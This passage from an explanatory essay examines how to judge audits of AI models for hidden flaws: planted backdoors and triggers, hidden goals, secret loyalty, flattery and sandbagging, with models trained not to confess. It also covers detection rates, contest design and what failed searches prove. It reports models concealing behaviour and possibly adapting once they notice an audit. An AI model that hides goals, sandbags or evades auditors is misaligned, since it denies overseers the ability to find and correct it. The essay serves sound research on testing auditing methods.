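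If Bowman had known that there were three saboteurs, his chance of naming the right three by luck would have been one in ten instead of one in thirty-two. The 6 per cent in the last row also needs correcting, because the blue team tried five methods. If all five had been useless and independent, the chance that at least one would get 11 or more right would have been about 26 per cent.

In a later round with language models, Balappanawar and colleagues' blue team identified the altered model immediately because it still contained the extra modules the red team had used to train it. The answer was correct and not a lucky guess, but the method would fail against anyone who removed those modules.

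### How the answer was planted

The largest of these tests measures how much the result depends on the red team's training method. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, in four versions each, for a total of 56 models. Half learned the behaviour from sample conversations and half from documents describing it, and all received further training not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times and ended each run with ten guesses. Another language model judged whether any guess was right.

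The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs when it used only ordinary conversation. The best tool, which used a helper model to write many opening passages for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58 per cent. Most of the gain came from models trained on documents, where the tool succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs. It helped much less on models trained on sample conversations, and barely helped on the half of those trained more strongly against confessing. An organiser who had tested only models trained on documents could honestly have reported a detection rate above 80 per cent.

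With ten guesses per run, an agent that knew the 14 possible behaviours could have named any ten and succeeded 71 per cent of the time. The agent didn't have that list and had to describe the behaviour in its own words, so luck plays a much smaller part, but flattery is an obvious guess for any chatbot. An organiser could estimate how much luck contributes by submitting the same ten stock guesses for every model. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

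### Scanners tested by their own developers

Developers usually test a scanner on models whose triggers they already know. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft trained their own backdoored models and report that their scanner recovered working triggers from a wide range of these models. They designed it to work without being given the trigger or its effect, which makes the result more convincing. But they knew both when they chose the scanner's settings, such as the lengths of the text fragments it examines and the number of ways it samples each model's output.

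*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests a newer method on two of the five backdoored models from the 2024 trigger-finding contest, whose triggers had been public for two years. The developers stopped at two because they expected nearly the same result from the other three. They may be right, since the five models differ only in the trigger. But readers can't count an expected success as an observed one, and testing the other three would have taken little effort.

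A developer who tries many versions of a scanner is in much the same position as a crowd of solvers. If thirty versions of a useless scanner were independent, there would be about a 47 per cent chance that at least one would get fifteen or more of the twenty coin-toss models right. Versions of the same program aren't independent, so the true figure is lower, but outsiders can't work it out without knowing how many versions the developer tried.

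According to *Competition Report*, the organisers of the 2024 contest scored twelve valid submissions on 2,300 questions they had kept back, so a trigger that worked only on the published questions would have done badly. One entrant recovered the planted trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and missed another by a single exclamation mark. Matches this long are hard to attribute to luck, although the organisers had narrowed the search a month before the deadline by announcing that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English. The winning team found a trigger for the same model that worked better than the planted one but shared no fragment of text with it.

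The organisers withheld questions but not models, which gave entrants a shortcut. The two best teams compared the five models and looked for fragments of text that one model represented differently from the rest. A defender with a single suspicious model can't do this. In a stricter contest, the organiser also withholds the models and runs each entrant's finished program on them. The score is then a fair estimate of how the program would do on other models made in the same way. The American standards agency NIST has tested backdoor detectors this way in a research programme called TrojAI.

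### What a failed search proves

When nobody finds a sealed answer, the result limits how good the solvers' methods can be. Suppose each of 100 comparable and independent attempts has the same probability p of succeeding. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^100. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295.

If 100 attempts produce no successes, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is below about 3 per cent, because at any higher rate, at least one success would have been more than 95 per cent likely. For any large number of attempts with no successes, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts.

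Roughly 100 people entered Jane Street's puzzle, and nobody found the backdoors in models 2 and 3. Applying the formula to all 100 could make the limit too low, because many of them may never have studied those models seriously. With 30 serious attempts, the limit rises to nearly 10 per cent. The attempts also weren't independent, since entrants read the same papers and exchanged ideas on the same forum. If all 100 had used only three methods, and each method would either work for everyone or for no one, the limit would be 63 per cent.

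Contest entrants also aren't a random sample of the people who might look for a backdoor. A professional team with its own computing cluster may decide that the prize isn't worth its time, and someone who finds a trigger with criminal uses may keep it secret. The limit applies only to attempts like those already made, not to a new technique or a more capable AI system next year.

A failed search also proves nothing about the solvers if the planted backdoor never worked, so an organiser who claims that no solver found the backdoor should open the commitment and show others that the trigger works.

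AI companies want to treat auditors' failure to find a hidden goal as evidence that a model doesn't have one. Marks told VentureBeat that a company could give a new model to the best auditors it knew, and that finding no hidden goal would "provide some assurance". Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the model has a hidden goal, and that the auditors would find such a goal 75 per cent of the time and never report one that wasn't there. If they find nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.25, so the odds of a hidden goal fall from 1:9 to 0.25:9, and its probability falls to 2.7 per cent. If the auditor is a single AI agent with the 13 per cent success rate from Anthropic's game, the probability falls only to 8.8 per cent. A second agent that tends to overlook the same things would add almost no further assurance.

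### Planted and natural cases

These calculations need a detection rate, and auditors can measure one only on flaws that somebody planted. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that planted behaviours may be unrepresentative of those in real models, so the measured rate could be too high or too low. Taylor and colleagues point out that their red team trained models directly to underperform, so the models didn't have to reason about it in writing, where an auditor might have read it. A model that came to sandbag by itself might reason openly and be easier to catch, or it might notice the audit and adapt, which would make it harder to catch.

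Planting a flaw also leaves traces that a natural flaw may not have. The leftover modules in the altered language model are an obvious example, and the documents in Anthropic's training data are another. Microsoft's scanner relies on a third, the memorised examples of the trigger.

Organisers can reduce the problem by planting each flaw in several ways, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, and reporting the results for each way separately. A method that succeeds on every version is more likely to succeed on a flaw that arose naturally, while a method that succeeds on only one is probably detecting the way that flaw was planted.

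Nobody has a sealed answer for a natural signal. When LIGO recorded a strong signal in September 2015, many members first suspected another blind injection. The people in charge of injections could confirm that they had planted nothing, but not what the signal was. To identify it, the physicists had to rely on its strength, its arrival at both observatories within a few thousandths of a second, and how well its shape matched the one calculated for a collision of two black holes.
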